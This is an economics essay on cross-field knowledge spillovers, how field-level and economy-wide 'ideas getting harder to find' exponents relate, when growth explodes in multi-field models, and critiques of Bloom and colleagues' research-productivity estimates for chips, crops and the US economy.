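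*Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) measured spillovers without relying on citations. It studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms, which some states top up with their own money. An earlier version, described in the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, matched the wording of the department's funding topics to patent classes and compared states that offered top-ups with states that did not. This let the researchers look for extra patents even where no document linked them to a grant.

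Myers and Lanahan estimate that for every patent a grant recipient produced, others produced three more because of spillovers. Sixty per cent of these spillovers occurred within the United States, and many were in technologies substantially different from those the grants targeted. Some of the three extra patents were in the targeted technology, so the estimate does not measure only knowledge that crossed between fields.

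This result is somewhat hard to reconcile with the finding of Acemoglu and colleagues that distant classes contribute almost nothing. Citations may miss much of the knowledge that comes from distant fields, since inventors do not always cite what they learned from. But a method that looks for effects across many technologies is also more likely to pick up coincidences. Citation networks probably understate how much knowledge comes from distant fields, though the evidence does not show by how much.

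### The average feedback from existing knowledge

Other economists estimate the knowledge-feedback exponent φ directly, by comparing new knowledge in a country or region with the stock already there. In *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, Neves and Sequeira (2018) averaged estimates from many such studies and examined why they differ. The average φ was slightly below one. Taken literally, this means β is only slightly above zero, so progress gets harder very slowly.

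In the studies Neves and Sequeira compare, estimates tend to be higher when a study accounts for foreign inputs and lower when it covers a region. Both patterns would make sense if narrow measures of knowledge leave out useful inflows. A region, for example, probably gets more of its ideas from outside its borders than a whole country does. But the studies may also differ in other ways. Foreign knowledge is also a poor proxy for knowledge from other fields, since a German chemist who learns from a Japanese chemist is still learning from someone in the same field.

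The average estimate of φ may be so close to one partly because of how economists measure knowledge. Many studies use the stock of past patents to explain the flow of new ones. If a country's yearly patenting grows at a steady rate, its stock eventually grows at the same rate, so the two rise in proportion even when the true φ is far below one. A study can separate φ from this pattern only if research effort varies enough on its own. Neves and Sequeira found lower estimates in studies that measured existing knowledge without using the patent stock, which is consistent with this explanation.

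### From patent responses to exponents

None of these numbers is a cross-field exponent. Liu and Ma come closest, because they use citation shares as exponents in their model. But a field's citation shares, including its citations to itself, always add up to one, so they may show how the total effect of knowledge divides between the fields it comes from, but not how large that total is. The basic model assumes a total at which ideas do not get harder to find when all fields advance together. A later version relaxes this assumption with a separate parameter, which citation shares cannot determine either.

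Units are another obstacle. φ_ij relates percentage changes in technology, whereas these studies relate patents to other patents, or to research funding. Suppose that field j produces 10% more patents a year for ten years and that field i then produces 2% more from the same research effort. Suppose also that every patent within a field improves its technology by the same percentage, as new records do on average in Kortum's model. Field i is then progressing 2% faster, but φ_ij still depends on how much technology field j's extra patents represent:

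| Field j's normal rate of progress | Extra technology in field j after ten years | Implied φ_ij |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 5% | 0.4 |
| 20% a year | 22% | 0.1 |

The same patent data are therefore consistent with exponents that differ by a factor of four. The calculation needs a further correction if the value of patents in either field has changed over time.

Patent counts also miss inflows that improve a technology directly, as the fertiliser did for existing crop varieties.

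To turn these responses into exponents, economists would need a measure of performance for both fields, such as crop yields or the cost of a calculation on a computer chip. They would also need data on research effort in the receiving field, because a breakthrough elsewhere can attract more researchers, and φ_ij measures only how much more productive a given number of researchers becomes. Liu and Ma control for research spending, but the 2.7 patents in the NIH study include those from any extra research that firms did in response to the new science.

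The receiving field's own fishing-out offsets some of the initial boost as its technology advances, so researchers need to follow performance year by year and estimate β along with φ_ij. They also need a change in the supplier's technology that is unrelated to opportunities in the receiving field. Tax changes and funding cut-offs can provide such a change, but performance and effort data are harder to find. Bloom and co-authors could not assemble the effort data even for lighting, and a study of two fields would also need performance data for both.

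## Deriving the economy-wide exponent from the exponents of fields

Economists do not have good estimates of cross-field exponents, but algebra can show what would follow from any given values. With several supplier fields, the idea production function for field i becomes

growth rate of A_i = θ_i · R_i^λ · A_i^(−β_i) · Π_j A_j^(φ_ij)

Π_j denotes the product of the technology levels of all the other fields, each raised to its cross-field exponent. A field that supplies nothing to field i has φ_ij = 0, so its term equals 1 and does not change the product.

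Write g_i for the growth rate of A_i and g_R for the growth rate of research effort, and suppose for simplicity that research effort grows equally fast in every field. On a balanced growth path the left-hand side is constant, so the growth rates of the terms on the right must add up to zero:

λ·g_R − β_i·g_i + Σ_j φ_ij·g_j = 0

and therefore

g_i = (λ·g_R + Σ_j φ_ij·g_j) / β_i

where Σ_j adds up the contributions of all suppliers. Without inflows, this is the earlier result that technology grows at r times the rate of research effort. With them, a field has a second source of growth, which works even if its own research effort is constant.

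The suppliers' contribution is also divided by β_i, so a field gets less lasting benefit from them if each of its advances makes the next one much harder. Suppose a supplier grows 10% a year and φ_ij is 0.5. The supplier then adds 10 percentage points to the field's growth if β_i is 0.5, but only 2.5 points if β_i is 2.

### The exponent a field seems to have

An economist who knows nothing about the suppliers sees only the field's own technology and research effort. If a supplier grows half as fast as the field, its technology doubles whenever the field's technology quadruples, so A_j rises in proportion to the square root of A_i. In general, A_j is proportional to A_i^(g_j/g_i). Substituting this into the equation removes the suppliers from view:

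growth rate of A_i = constant · R_i^λ · A_i^(−β_eff)

where β_eff = β_i − Σ_j φ_ij·(g_j/g_i)

The effective difficulty exponent, β_eff, equals the field's own exponent minus a term for each supplier. Each term depends on how fast that supplier advances relative to the field.

Suppose a field has β = 1.25 and one supplier with φ_ij = 0.5. If the supplier grows as fast as the field, the effective exponent is 1.25 − 0.5 = 0.75. If the supplier grows half as fast, only half of the 0.5 is subtracted, which leaves 1.0. If the supplier does not grow, the effective exponent is the field's own 1.25.

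A supplier can also grow faster than the field it supplies. If this one grew 2.5 times as fast, the effective exponent would be zero, and the field's ideas would not appear to get harder to find. The field ends up in this state if its research effort stops growing while the supplier keeps growing at a steady rate.

A field's effective exponent can therefore change while β_i and φ_ij stay the same. It changes when a supplier speeds up or slows down. It also changes when the field's own research effort grows at a different rate, because that alters how fast the field advances relative to its suppliers.

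### One field on both sides of r = 1

Suppose this field's research effort grows 20% a year, the supplier grows 16% a year, and λ is 1. Its own-field returns, with the supplier held still, are

r = λ/β = 1/1.25 = 0.8

so its researchers alone would sustain growth of 0.8 × 20% = 16% a year. With the supplier, the field grows at

(1 × 20% + 0.5 × 16%) / 1.25 = 28% / 1.25 = 22.4% a year

An economist who credits all of this growth to the field's own research divides 22.4% by 20% and gets apparent returns of 1.12. The effective exponent gives the same answer. The supplier grows 16/22.4 = 0.714 times as fast as the field, so β_eff is 1.25 − 0.5 × 0.714 = 0.89, and the apparent returns are 1/0.89 = 1.12.

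The field thus has returns of 0.8 by one measure and 1.12 by the other. In the model of automated software research, growth dwindles if r is below 1 and explodes if r is above 1, so the choice of measure can reverse the forecast. The relevant value is 0.8 if AI takes over the research in this field alone and the supplier does not speed up in response.

The table shows how the apparent returns depend on the supplier when nothing changes in the field itself.

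| Supplier's growth | Field's growth | Apparent returns | Effective β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16% | 22.4% | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 26.7% | 26.7% | 1.33 | 0.75 |

Faster growth in a field's research effort lowers its apparent returns. If the supplier still grows 16% a year but the field's research effort grows 40% instead of 20%, the field grows 38.4% a year and its apparent returns fall to 0.96. A young field that attracts researchers quickly may therefore have lower apparent returns than an older one with the same exponents and the same supplier.

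Economists cannot tell the two measures apart using data from a period of steady growth. As long as the supplier grows 0.714 times as fast as the field, the data fit β = 0.89 with no inflow, β = 1.25 with φ_ij = 0.5, and β = 2 with φ_ij = 1.55 equally well. More years of the same steady growth would not help, because the ratio of the two growth rates would stay the same. Economists need data from a period when the supplier's growth rate changed relative to the field's.

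Such a change would also make a forecast based on the apparent returns wrong. If the supplier suddenly stops advancing while the field's research effort keeps growing 20% a year, the field's growth falls from 22.4% to 17.9% after five years and 16.6% after ten, approaching 16%. Its technology improves about 6.3-fold over those ten years, but a forecaster who relied on r = 1.12 would have predicted a 9.4-fold improvement.

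### From two fields to an economy

The supplier in this example could be an ordinary field with no suppliers of its own. If its β is also 1.25 and its research effort also grows 20% a year, it grows 0.8 × 20% = 16% a year, as assumed. Together the two fields form a small economy in which knowledge flows only from the supplier to the other field.

The economy's technology grows at an average of the two rates, weighted by how much each field matters to output. If consumers spend half their money on each field's products, it grows at 19.2%, the average of 22.4% and 16%. Dividing by the 20% growth in research effort gives economy-wide returns of 0.96, which corresponds to a β of 1.04. Both fields have a β of 1.25, so averaging their exponents would overstate how hard ideas are to find in the economy as a whole.

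The difference is larger when knowledge flows both ways. If the second field also benefits from the first, with the same cross-field exponent of 0.5, each extra percentage point of growth in either field adds 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 points to the other. Each field's own research supports 16% growth a year. Inflows from the other field add 6.4 points, this faster growth adds another 2.56 points, and so on in smaller and smaller steps. The total is 16% / (1 − 0.4) = 26.7% a year, which means economy-wide returns of 1.33 and a β of 0.75.

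Each field on its own has a φ of −0.25, so fishing-out dominates within it. The two-field economy has a φ of +0.25, so standing on shoulders dominates overall. The first value applies when the other field does not advance, and the second applies when both fields advance together.

In an intermediate case, only the first field gets extra researchers. Its technology improves, which helps the second field, and the second field's progress then helps the first. Every 1% of extra research effort eventually raises the first field's technology by 0.95%, compared with 0.8% if the second field could not respond and 1.33% if both fields received the extra effort. A government deciding whether to expand research in one field would use the 0.95% figure, or a somewhat higher one if it also values the 0.38% gain in the second field.

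The same calculation works for any number of fields. The economy-wide exponent is more stable than a single field's effective exponent, because when research effort grows equally fast everywhere, the fields' own exponents and the links between them determine how fast each field advances relative to the others. But the economy-wide exponent still depends on where research happens, and it rises if researchers move from supplier fields to receiving fields year after year, even though no field's exponents have changed.

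### Fields that run down alone and explode together

The steps in the two-field example shrank because each was 0.4 times the one before. If the factor had been 1 or more, the steps would not have added up to a finite growth rate, and there would have been no balanced growth path.

Davidson and colleagues generalise this condition in their Proposition 1. The calculation starts with a matrix, a table with one row and one column for each field. The entry in row i and column j is φ_ij/β_i, the growth that one extra percentage point of growth in field j eventually adds to field i. Applying the matrix once shows how a boost to some fields affects the fields they supply. Applying it again shows the effect on the fields that those supply, and so on.

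After many rounds, the boost changes by the same factor per round on average, and this factor is the matrix's spectral radius. The boost grows as it circulates if the spectral radius is above 1, and shrinks if it is below 1, because fishing-out then absorbs the boost faster than the links between fields can pass it on.

The outcome depends on the spectral radius. Unless growth explodes, it also depends on whether research effort keeps growing. The table assumes that every field draws on every other, directly or through other fields.

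| Spectral radius | Constant research effort | Steadily growing research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Growth rate falls towards zero | Growth rate is constant |
| Exactly 1 | Growth rate is constant | Growth rate keeps rising, but technology stays finite |
| Above 1 | Explosive growth | Explosive growth |

With two fields, a boost has to go from the first to the second and back again to complete a loop. The two entries it passes through are φ_21/β_2 and φ_12/β_1, so it returns larger than it started if their product is above 1. Growth therefore explodes if

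β_1·β_2 < φ_12·φ_21

Growth can accelerate in both fields even if β_1 and β_2 are well above zero, so that growth in each field would slow if the other stopped advancing. Suppose both fields have β = 1.25, both cross-field exponents are 1.5, and research effort is constant. If technology initially grows 2% a year in both fields, the rate reaches 4% after 100 years, 8% after 150 and 40% after 190, and technology becomes infinite after 200. If one field stopped advancing at the start, the other's growth rate would fall to 1% after 40 years.

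Growth can explode even if one link is fairly weak, provided the other is strong enough. Suppose β_1 = 1 and φ_12 = 2, while β_2 = 1.5 and φ_21 = 1. Growth explodes because 1 × 1.5 is less than 2 × 1, even though the second field would lose more to fishing-out than it gained from the first if both advanced at the same rate. The strong spillover into the first field makes it grow 1.75 times as fast as the second, which is fast enough for the second field to gain more from the first than it loses to fishing-out.

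If either link is zero, however, there is no loop. A field that receives enormous inflows from a supplier but sends nothing back cannot speed up that supplier, so growth does not explode as long as each field's own β is positive. Most of the citation evidence suggests that flows run mainly from supplier fields to receivers. To judge whether a loop is strong enough to cause explosive growth, economists would also need to measure the weak return flows, which are the hardest to detect.

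Unlike the exponents it is calculated from, the spectral radius does not depend on how economists measure technology. If they measured the second field's technology as the square of the original measure, β_2 and φ_12 would both halve. Both sides of the two-field condition would also halve, so the change would not affect whether the condition holds.

The spectral radius is probably below 1 for economies in which people do the research. The evidence against φ = 1 applies here too. If the spectral radius were 1 or more, American growth should have sped up as research effort rose, but it did not.

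The economy-wide returns of 1.33 in the earlier example are consistent with this. The example's spectral radius is only 0.4, and its growth is steady as long as people do the research. The threshold r = 1 applies when better technology also supplies more research effort. Automation creates this link, because software that does part of the research in a field acts as an additional inflow to that field. Davidson and colleagues add a second loop through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research. Either loop can push a network past a threshold that it would not reach through knowledge flows alone.

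### What earlier models assumed about the links

Economists built models with several research fields long before anyone applied them to AI, mostly to find out whether governments can permanently raise growth. The answer depended on how they assumed the fields were linked.

Liu and Ma assume that each field's exponents on existing knowledge, including its own, sum to one. If field 1 draws 0.6 of its knowledge from itself and 0.4 from field 2, a rise in field 1's technology makes its percentage progress harder with a net exponent of 0.4, and the inflow from field 2 has the same exponent. Every row of the matrix therefore sums to 1, so the spectral radius is 1 and the model is on the boundary by construction.

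Liu and Ma choose this assumption partly because it makes the model easy to solve, and they note that it rules out explosive growth. Their equation for progress also rules it out. The equation makes a field's growth rate depend on the logarithm of new innovation relative to existing knowledge, so doubling the number of scientists adds a fixed number of percentage points to growth instead of multiplying it. If the exponents added up to more than one, growth rates could rise without limit, but technology would still not become infinite in finite time. Because the model rules out an explosion by construction, it is not evidence against one.

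The assumption also makes government policy look more powerful. In their model, a one-off shift of scientists towards the fields that supply the most knowledge permanently raises the growth rate. If the spectral radius were below 1 and total research effort grew as before, the same shift would raise growth only temporarily.

The model in *Endogenous vs. Semi-endogenous Growth in a Two-R&D-Sector Model* (Li 1999) suggests that such boundary cases are unlikely to hold. It has two kinds of research: inventing new products, such as the laser, and improving existing ones, for example by adapting the laser for surgery. Several economists had proposed models of this sort in the 1990s, in which research subsidies could raise growth permanently. In these models the number of products grows with the population, so each product keeps a constant number of researchers, who can improve it at a constant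 percentage rate.

Li pointed out that these models allowed little or no knowledge to flow between the two kinds of research. Once he added such flows, the balanced growth path gave two equations for two growth rates. Unless the equations happen to be identical, they have a single solution, which depends only on population growth and the spillover exponents. Subsidies then increase the share of people who do research but don't change long-run growth. Policy can affect long-run growth only if two pairs of exponents match exactly. Li (2002), in *Growth and scale effects*, extended the argument to k research fields and found that at least k such matches are necessary. A more realistic model with more dimensions, such as one that treats a computer's chips, memory and screen separately, would need even more matches.

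The argument takes the exponents as given, and Li acknowledged that this may be wrong. Firms have to invest in training and research facilities before they can use knowledge from outside, so the strength of the links may respond to economic incentives. In principle, those incentives could push the exponents towards the special values. Li knew of no mechanism that would do this, but left the question open.

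His model also differs from the network of Davidson and colleagues in that progress in one field can hinder the other. A new product has to match the quality of existing ones, so rising quality makes inventing one harder. A growing number of products spreads the researchers who improve them more thinly. These effects can outweigh knowledge spillovers, so φ_ij can be negative.

This means a field that would explode on its own can grow steadily because another field holds it back, which is the opposite of the two-field explosion. Suppose invention gets easier as products accumulate (β = −0.2) but rising quality slows it (a cross-field exponent of −0.5), while quality research has β = 0.7 and benefits from new products with an exponent of +0.5. If research effort grows 1% a year, the number of products grows steadily at 1.8% a year and quality at 2.7%.

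The restraint works here because new products speed up quality research, which then slows invention. Li also derives steady growth paths for other combinations of exponents, but those paths may not be stable. If new products slowed quality research instead, and the division of researchers between the two fields stayed fixed, a small lead in invention could grow until invention exploded.

Industries advance at very different speeds, which fits poorly with Liu and Ma's model, where all fields grow at the same rate in the long run. In the balanced growth equation, an industry can grow faster than others because its ideas run down more slowly (a low β), because it loses less to duplicated effort (a high λ), or because it receives larger inflows. Ngai and Samaniego (2008), in *Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries*, tried to determine which of these matters most in the United States.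 They concluded that industries differ mainly in how much new knowledge builds on earlier knowledge, which corresponds to differences in β. Patent citations suggested to them that spillovers were fairly weak between industries but large between firms in the same industry.

A year later, Ngai and Samaniego reached a different conclusion in a revised paper, *Accounting for research and productivity growth across industries* (2009; journal version 2011). They reported that differences in knowledge spillovers large enough to explain productivity growth would imply the wrong pattern of research spending. By elimination, the main difference between industries seemed to be how quickly the returns to extra research diminish, which corresponds to λ.

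The two explanations can fit the same growth rates. An industry with λ = 0.8 and β = 1 and one with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5 both have own-field returns of 0.8. But if both receive an inflow with φ_ij = 0.25, an extra percentage point of growth in the supplier adds 0.25 points to growth in the first industry and 0.5 points in the second. With human researchers, λ does not appear in the matrix, so two economies whose industries have identical returns to research can be at different distances from the explosive threshold.

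## Why measured values differ between single fields and the whole economy

Economists have used the same method to estimate β for the whole economy and for several single fields. The largest set of estimates is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a working paper whose journal version appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. In the working paper, β is 0.2 for computer chips and 3.4 for the American economy. If single fields run down while the economy keeps opening new ones, β should instead be higher in the single fields.

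### Counting researchers by what they cost

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the percentage growth of technology divided by research effort. When λ is 1, research productivity falls by β% for each 1% rise in technology. So if technology grows 2% a year and research productivity falls 4% a year, β is 2.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. If that average is $100,000, a company that spends $10 million has 100 "effective" researchers, even if half of the money goes on equipment. The paper divides by wages rather than prices because its question is whether a constant number of people can keep technology growing at a constant rate. Dividing by wages also corrects for talent, since a company that has to hire weaker researchers pays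 them less. But when laboratory equipment gets cheaper, the same spending buys more of it, and the gain counts as higher research productivity. The measure therefore already includes some help from other fields.

They set λ to 1 because economists disagree about its value. For the whole economy, a λ of 0.75 would lower β from 3.4 to about 2.7, but the returns to research, λ/β, would stay just under 0.3.

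### Falling research productivity

American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth has slowed somewhat. Research productivity has therefore fallen 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. Most of that fall comes from the increase in research effort, and the slowdown in TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

Bloom and colleagues use Moore's law to measure research productivity for chips. They assume that the number of transistors on a chip grew at a constant 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. Research effort at semiconductor firms and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year.

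| Case | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930s to 2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Chips | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Corn, seeds and crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 5-fold | down 12-fold | 4.5 |
| Soybeans, seed research | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 19-fold | 6.3 |
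| Wheat, seed research | 1969–2009 | up 6-fold | down 12-fold | 6.8 |
| Cotton, seed research | 1969–2009 | up 11-fold | down 4-fold | 2.5 |
| Cotton, seeds and crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold | −0.9 |
| 469 listed firms, by sales | three decades | up 4-fold | down 9-fold | 1.1 |

The crop figures depend heavily on which research is included. Adding work on herbicides and pesticides lowers corn's β from 7.2 to 4.5, because spending on crop protection grew more slowly than spending on seeds. The same change makes cotton's β negative.

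Chips raise the same difficulty. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, research productivity fell 8-fold instead of 18-fold. When they counted only Intel, which did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, research productivity fell 347-fold. But because chip density grew so fast, these choices only move β between about 0.14 and 0.39, so the definition of the field cannot explain the gap between chips and the whole economy.

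In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured output in absolute rather than percentage terms. The number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year shows little trend, although research effort at pharmaceutical companies rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014. Even with a recent rise in approvals, research productivity fell 5-fold. This test is stricter than the others, because constant absolute output per researcher would already imply a β of 1.

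For diseases, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares years of life saved with the number of clinical trials. Each cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Productivity had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s before this fall, so a single β cannot describe cancer research. New knowledge from outside the field could explain the rise, as could earlier cancer research that took years to produce results.

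The firm figures are the weakest, because a company's sales can slow when its market fills up or a competitor arrives. Bloom and colleagues also left out decades in which a firm shrank. When they kept firms with low or negative growth in the sample, research productivity still fell 6- to 8-fold over three decades. The journal version added census data on American manufacturers. According to Bui's (2025) lecture slides, also titled *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, research productivity in these data fell 7.8% a year. It still fell 6.0% a year when the researchers counted scientists directly instead of dividing spending by wages, so that method does not fully explain the fall.

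### Chips against the economy

Taken at face value, these estimates give returns to research of about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the whole economy. This means a 1% rise in research effort would eventually raise chip density by about 5% but TFP by only about 0.3%.

The crops fit the expected pattern better. When only seed research is counted, three of the four have a β well above the economy's, as they should if ideas run out faster in narrow fields than in the whole economy. So the puzzle is mostly about chips and, to a lesser extent, firms.

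Bloom and colleagues argue that chips are useful in so many products that demand led firms to keep expanding chip research even as it became less productive. The expansion itself lowered research productivity because it advanced the technology so far. Chips can therefore have both a steep fall in research productivity and a low β. This explanation is sound, but they overstate it by claiming that research grew faster in chips than anywhere else in the economy. In their own table, seed research on corn and soybeans grew faster, at nearly 8% a year. The explanation also leaves open why β is so low for chips.

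The economy's own β is also less certain than the fall in research productivity. Bui reports that Bloom and colleagues argue that a constant error in measured growth would not change their conclusion, because research effort doubles every 10 to 15 years and no plausible error grows that fast. This argument holds for the direction of research productivity, but a constant error would still change β. If official statistics understated TFP growth by one percentage point every year, research productivity would still have fallen more than 30-fold, but β would be about 2 instead of 3.4.

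American TFP also benefits from research abroad, which the effort figures leave out. If that research grew faster than American research, the true β would be higher. For example, if total effort grew 6% a year, β would be about 4.5.

### Transistors and TFP are different units

The value of β depends on how economists measure technology. Suppose one measure, B, is a power of another:

B = A^k

Then B grows k times as fast as A in percentage terms. Multiplying the idea production function for A by k, and replacing A with B^(1/k), gives

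growth rate of B = k · θ · R^λ · B^(−β/k)

So β becomes β/k and the returns to research become k·r.

For example, if engineers halve the width of every feature on a chip, four times as many features fit in the same area. Density, the number of features per square centimetre, is therefore the square of fineness, the number of features that fit along one centimetre. Chips have a β of 0.2 and an r of 5 when measured by density, but the same chips and engineers give a β of 0.4 and an r of 2.5 when the measure is fineness.

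Bloom and colleagues give no β for medicine on the grounds that it would depend on the choice of units, but this is also true of every other row. Measuring corn in kilograms instead of bushels does not change its percentage growth rate, but measuring chips by area instead of width does change theirs.

Comparing chips with the whole economy requires converting density into TFP. Suppose chips make up 2% of the economy's costs and doubling density halves the cost of a given amount of computing hardware. A 1% rise in density then raises the economy's TFP by about 0.02%, so k is 0.02. The table repeats the calculation for three assumed cost shares.

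| Chips' share of costs | Chips' contribution to TFP growth | β in TFP units | r in TFP units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.35 points a year | 20 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 0.7 points a year | 10 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 1.75 points a year | 4 | 0.25 |

Chips are above the economy's 3.4 even in the last row, and a 5% share is almost certainly too high. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) puts all the industries that produce information technology at less than 5% of national income. A 5% share would also mean that chips contributed 1.75 percentage points a year to TFP growth, when TFP in the whole economy grew by only about 1.5% a year.

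This conversion reverses the ranking, but that doesn't show that ideas are getting harder to find faster in chips than in the whole economy. Any single industry supplies only part of the economy's growth, so if its research effort grows as fast as everyone else's, its β in these units has to be higher than the economy's, however quickly its ideas are getting harder to find. The conversion also misses part of what chips contribute. When a bank buys more computers because they have become cheaper, statisticians record the resulting output as a return to capital rather than as TFP.

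Another option is to compare the chip industry's TFP with TFP elsewhere, so that a 1% fall in the cost of making chips counts the same as a 1% fall in the cost of making anything else. According to Bui, in the journal version, research productivity measured this way fell by a factor of 5 to 13 from 1975 to 2011, depending on which research is counted. If the industry's TFP grew 15% a year while its research productivity fell 5.6% a year, β would be about 0.4, still far below the economy's.

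The cost-share conversion measures how much chip research adds to national productivity. The returns are low on that measure because chips are a small part of the economy. The conversion using the industry's own TFP measures how quickly chipmaking itself gets harder to improve. Chips still look unusually favourable on that measure, so the difference in units explains only part of the original gap.

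### Outside ideas in the chip figures

Part of the remaining gap may come from ideas that chip researchers did not have to find themselves. Bloom and colleagues give the example of a discovery in materials science that improves computer chips. They argue that such outside help would raise the measured productivity of chip research, so it cannot explain why that productivity fell unless the help was greater in the 1970s than later. They know of no evidence that it was.

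Their reply settles their question of whether research productivity is falling. But it also means that 0.2 is an effective exponent that already includes the inflows, so the field's own β may be higher. Suppose outside knowledge made chip researchers 7% more productive every year. Without it, their productivity would have fallen by about 14% a year instead of 7%, so the field's own β would be 0.4 instead of 0.2, and its own returns would be 2.5 instead of 5.

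Inflows from other fields would have to be much larger to bring own-field returns, measured by density, below 1. They would have to add about 28% a year to the productivity of chip research. A supplier field with a cross-field exponent of 1 could add that much only by advancing 28% a year itself, and few fields advance that fast. Computing is an exception, and engineers design chips on computers, but the help computers give comes largely from earlier chips, so it is the field's own feedback.

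The figure for the whole economy already includes spillovers between American fields, as well as every field that opened up after 1930. Even with these new sources of ideas, research productivity fell 41-fold.

The choice of cases also affects the measured values. Bui asks whether Bloom and colleagues' focus on established technologies biases their results. For chips, the bias probably lowers β, since Moore's law is well known because it held for so long. The economy's average includes many industries that improved much less. Bloom and colleagues suggest that education and the speed of aeroplanes may have a high β. If chips improved 35% a year and made up 2% of costs, productivity in the rest of the economy needed to grow only 0.8% a year for TFP to grow 1.5%. If research productivity in the rest of the economy also fell 5.1% a year, its β would be about 6.

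### New product lines

Research productivity can fall across the economy without any single product becoming harder to improve. Dinopoulos and Thompson, Peretto, Young, and Howitt made this point in separate papers in 1998 and 1999, using models of the kind Li criticised, in which the number of products grows with the population.

Imagine an economy in which 100 researchers work on 10 products, 10 to each, and every product improves 1.5% a year. Later there are 2,300 researchers and 230 products. Each product still has 10 researchers and still improves 1.5% a year. An economist who looked only at the totals would conclude that research productivity had fallen 23-fold, although it had not changed for any product.

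This is why Bloom and colleagues studied single products. For chips and most of the crops, the number of researchers per product rose and research productivity fell. They also looked at single firms, in case each firm makes its own variety, and found that research productivity fell in more than 85% of them. This evidence does not fit constant research productivity within products.

But the opposite is also possible. Each product line might run out of improvements while people keep inventing new ones, from steam power to electricity, the combustion engine, semiconductors and gene editing, as in Evenson and Kislev's model with many technologies. Case studies of existing products would then show falling research productivity everywhere, even if ideas as a whole were no harder to find.

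Bloom and colleagues answer this by considering the extreme case, in which existing products never improve and all growth comes from new ones. TFP growth then measures how fast people invent new products, and total research effort measures the work of inventing them. The economy-wide figures therefore apply directly, and they show a 41-fold fall in research productivity.

They acknowledge that the two pieces of evidence together leave one gap. All of the increase in research might have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number of people kept inventing new ones as successfully as before. They consider this unlikely because no growth model they know of produces it when the population is growing. It also seems odd that firms would put every additional researcher into work with falling returns and none into work with steady returns. The gap could still matter if companies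 cannot easily profit from founding a new field, but that would need separate evidence.

The answer shows that new product lines do not fully make up for depletion. They may still make up for part of it, because the economy-wide β might have been even higher without semiconductors and gene editing.

### Does knowledge help or hinder firms?

Some critics accept that research productivity has fallen but doubt that fishing-out is the reason. Klüppel and Knott (2022), in *Are ideas being fished out?*, found that American firms produce more new knowledge when the existing stock of knowledge is larger. They also tested Jones's model on Bloom and colleagues' data and reported increasing returns to the knowledge stock.

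Existing knowledge can have a positive effect even when β is positive. Chips, for example, have a β of 0.2 and a φ of 0.8. But the economy's β of 3.4 implies a φ of −2.4, and most of the crop estimates are even further from Klüppel and Knott's result. Increasing returns in the strict sense would require a φ above 1, which is hard to reconcile with the economy's record unless something else was lowering research productivity.

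Klüppel and Knott did find such a downward pull. Research productivity still declined from year to year after they accounted for knowledge and research labour. They take this as a sign that something other than fishing-out is responsible. But we would also expect productivity to decline at all firms at once if they were all drawing on the same shrinking pool of ideas. A firm with more knowledge could then do better than its rivals in any given year even as the pool shrank for everyone.

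Their other evidence is weaker. They observe that the most productive firms have become more productive over time, but the best of a large group can improve while the average gets worse, especially if the group grows. They also argue that the internet, GPS and smartphones would not be such recent inventions if ideas were running out. But depletion makes discoveries more expensive rather than impossible, and the world was spending far more on research by the time these were invented.

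### Delay and decay in agriculture

Crop research raises two measurement problems of its own. A new variety can take many years to develop and longer to spread, so today's yields partly reflect research from earlier decades. Pests and diseases also adapt to existing varieties, so some research only prevents losses.

A fixed delay between research and its effect on yields matters if most of the increase in research came late, but not if research grew at a steady rate, because it was then growing as fast 20 years ago as it is today. Bloom and colleagues compare each year's research with yield growth over the following five years, which may be too short. If much of the 23-fold rise in corn seed research came near the end of the period, some of the resulting yield gains had not reached farmers by 2009.

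Decay makes the fall in research productivity look steeper than it was. Corn yields grew roughly 2% a year at first and 0.9% later. If they would have shrunk 1% a year without new research, then research contributed 3% a year at first and 1.9% later. Its productivity therefore fell about 36-fold instead of 52-fold, which is still a very large fall.

Neither problem therefore seems big enough to remove the decline for corn, but both make the exact values of β for crops doubtful. An essay in the OECD book also reports that broader measures of American farm technology have slowed, and that a changing climate or more pests do not easily explain this.

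### Ideas that do not turn into growth

Other critics argue that researchers find as many ideas as ever, but the economy gets less growth from them. Bloom and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They infer new ideas from growth, and write that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, separated the two steps by following the patents of all American firms over 45 years. They found that patents per unit of research input have risen on average. Firms whose patents grow faster also have faster growth in output per worker, and this link has stayed fairly steady. But the growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined.

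An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives figures from the 2025 version of the study. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen 50% since 1977, though the uncertainty is large enough that it may not have risen at all. The number of breakthrough patents per dollar has tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The average patent's value, as measured by the stock market, has fallen.

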